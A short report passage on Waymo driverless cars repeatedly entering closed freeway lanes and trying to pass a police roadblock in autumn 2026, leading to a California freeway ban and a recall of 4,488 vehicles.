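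Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, without any collisions or injuries (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In another incident, a car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and it briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, 2026, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*).

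Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. In late November, it was still working on a permanent remedy. Keeping the cars off freeways takes effect immediately and requires no new model, while a retrained student would have to go through testing and staged release again.
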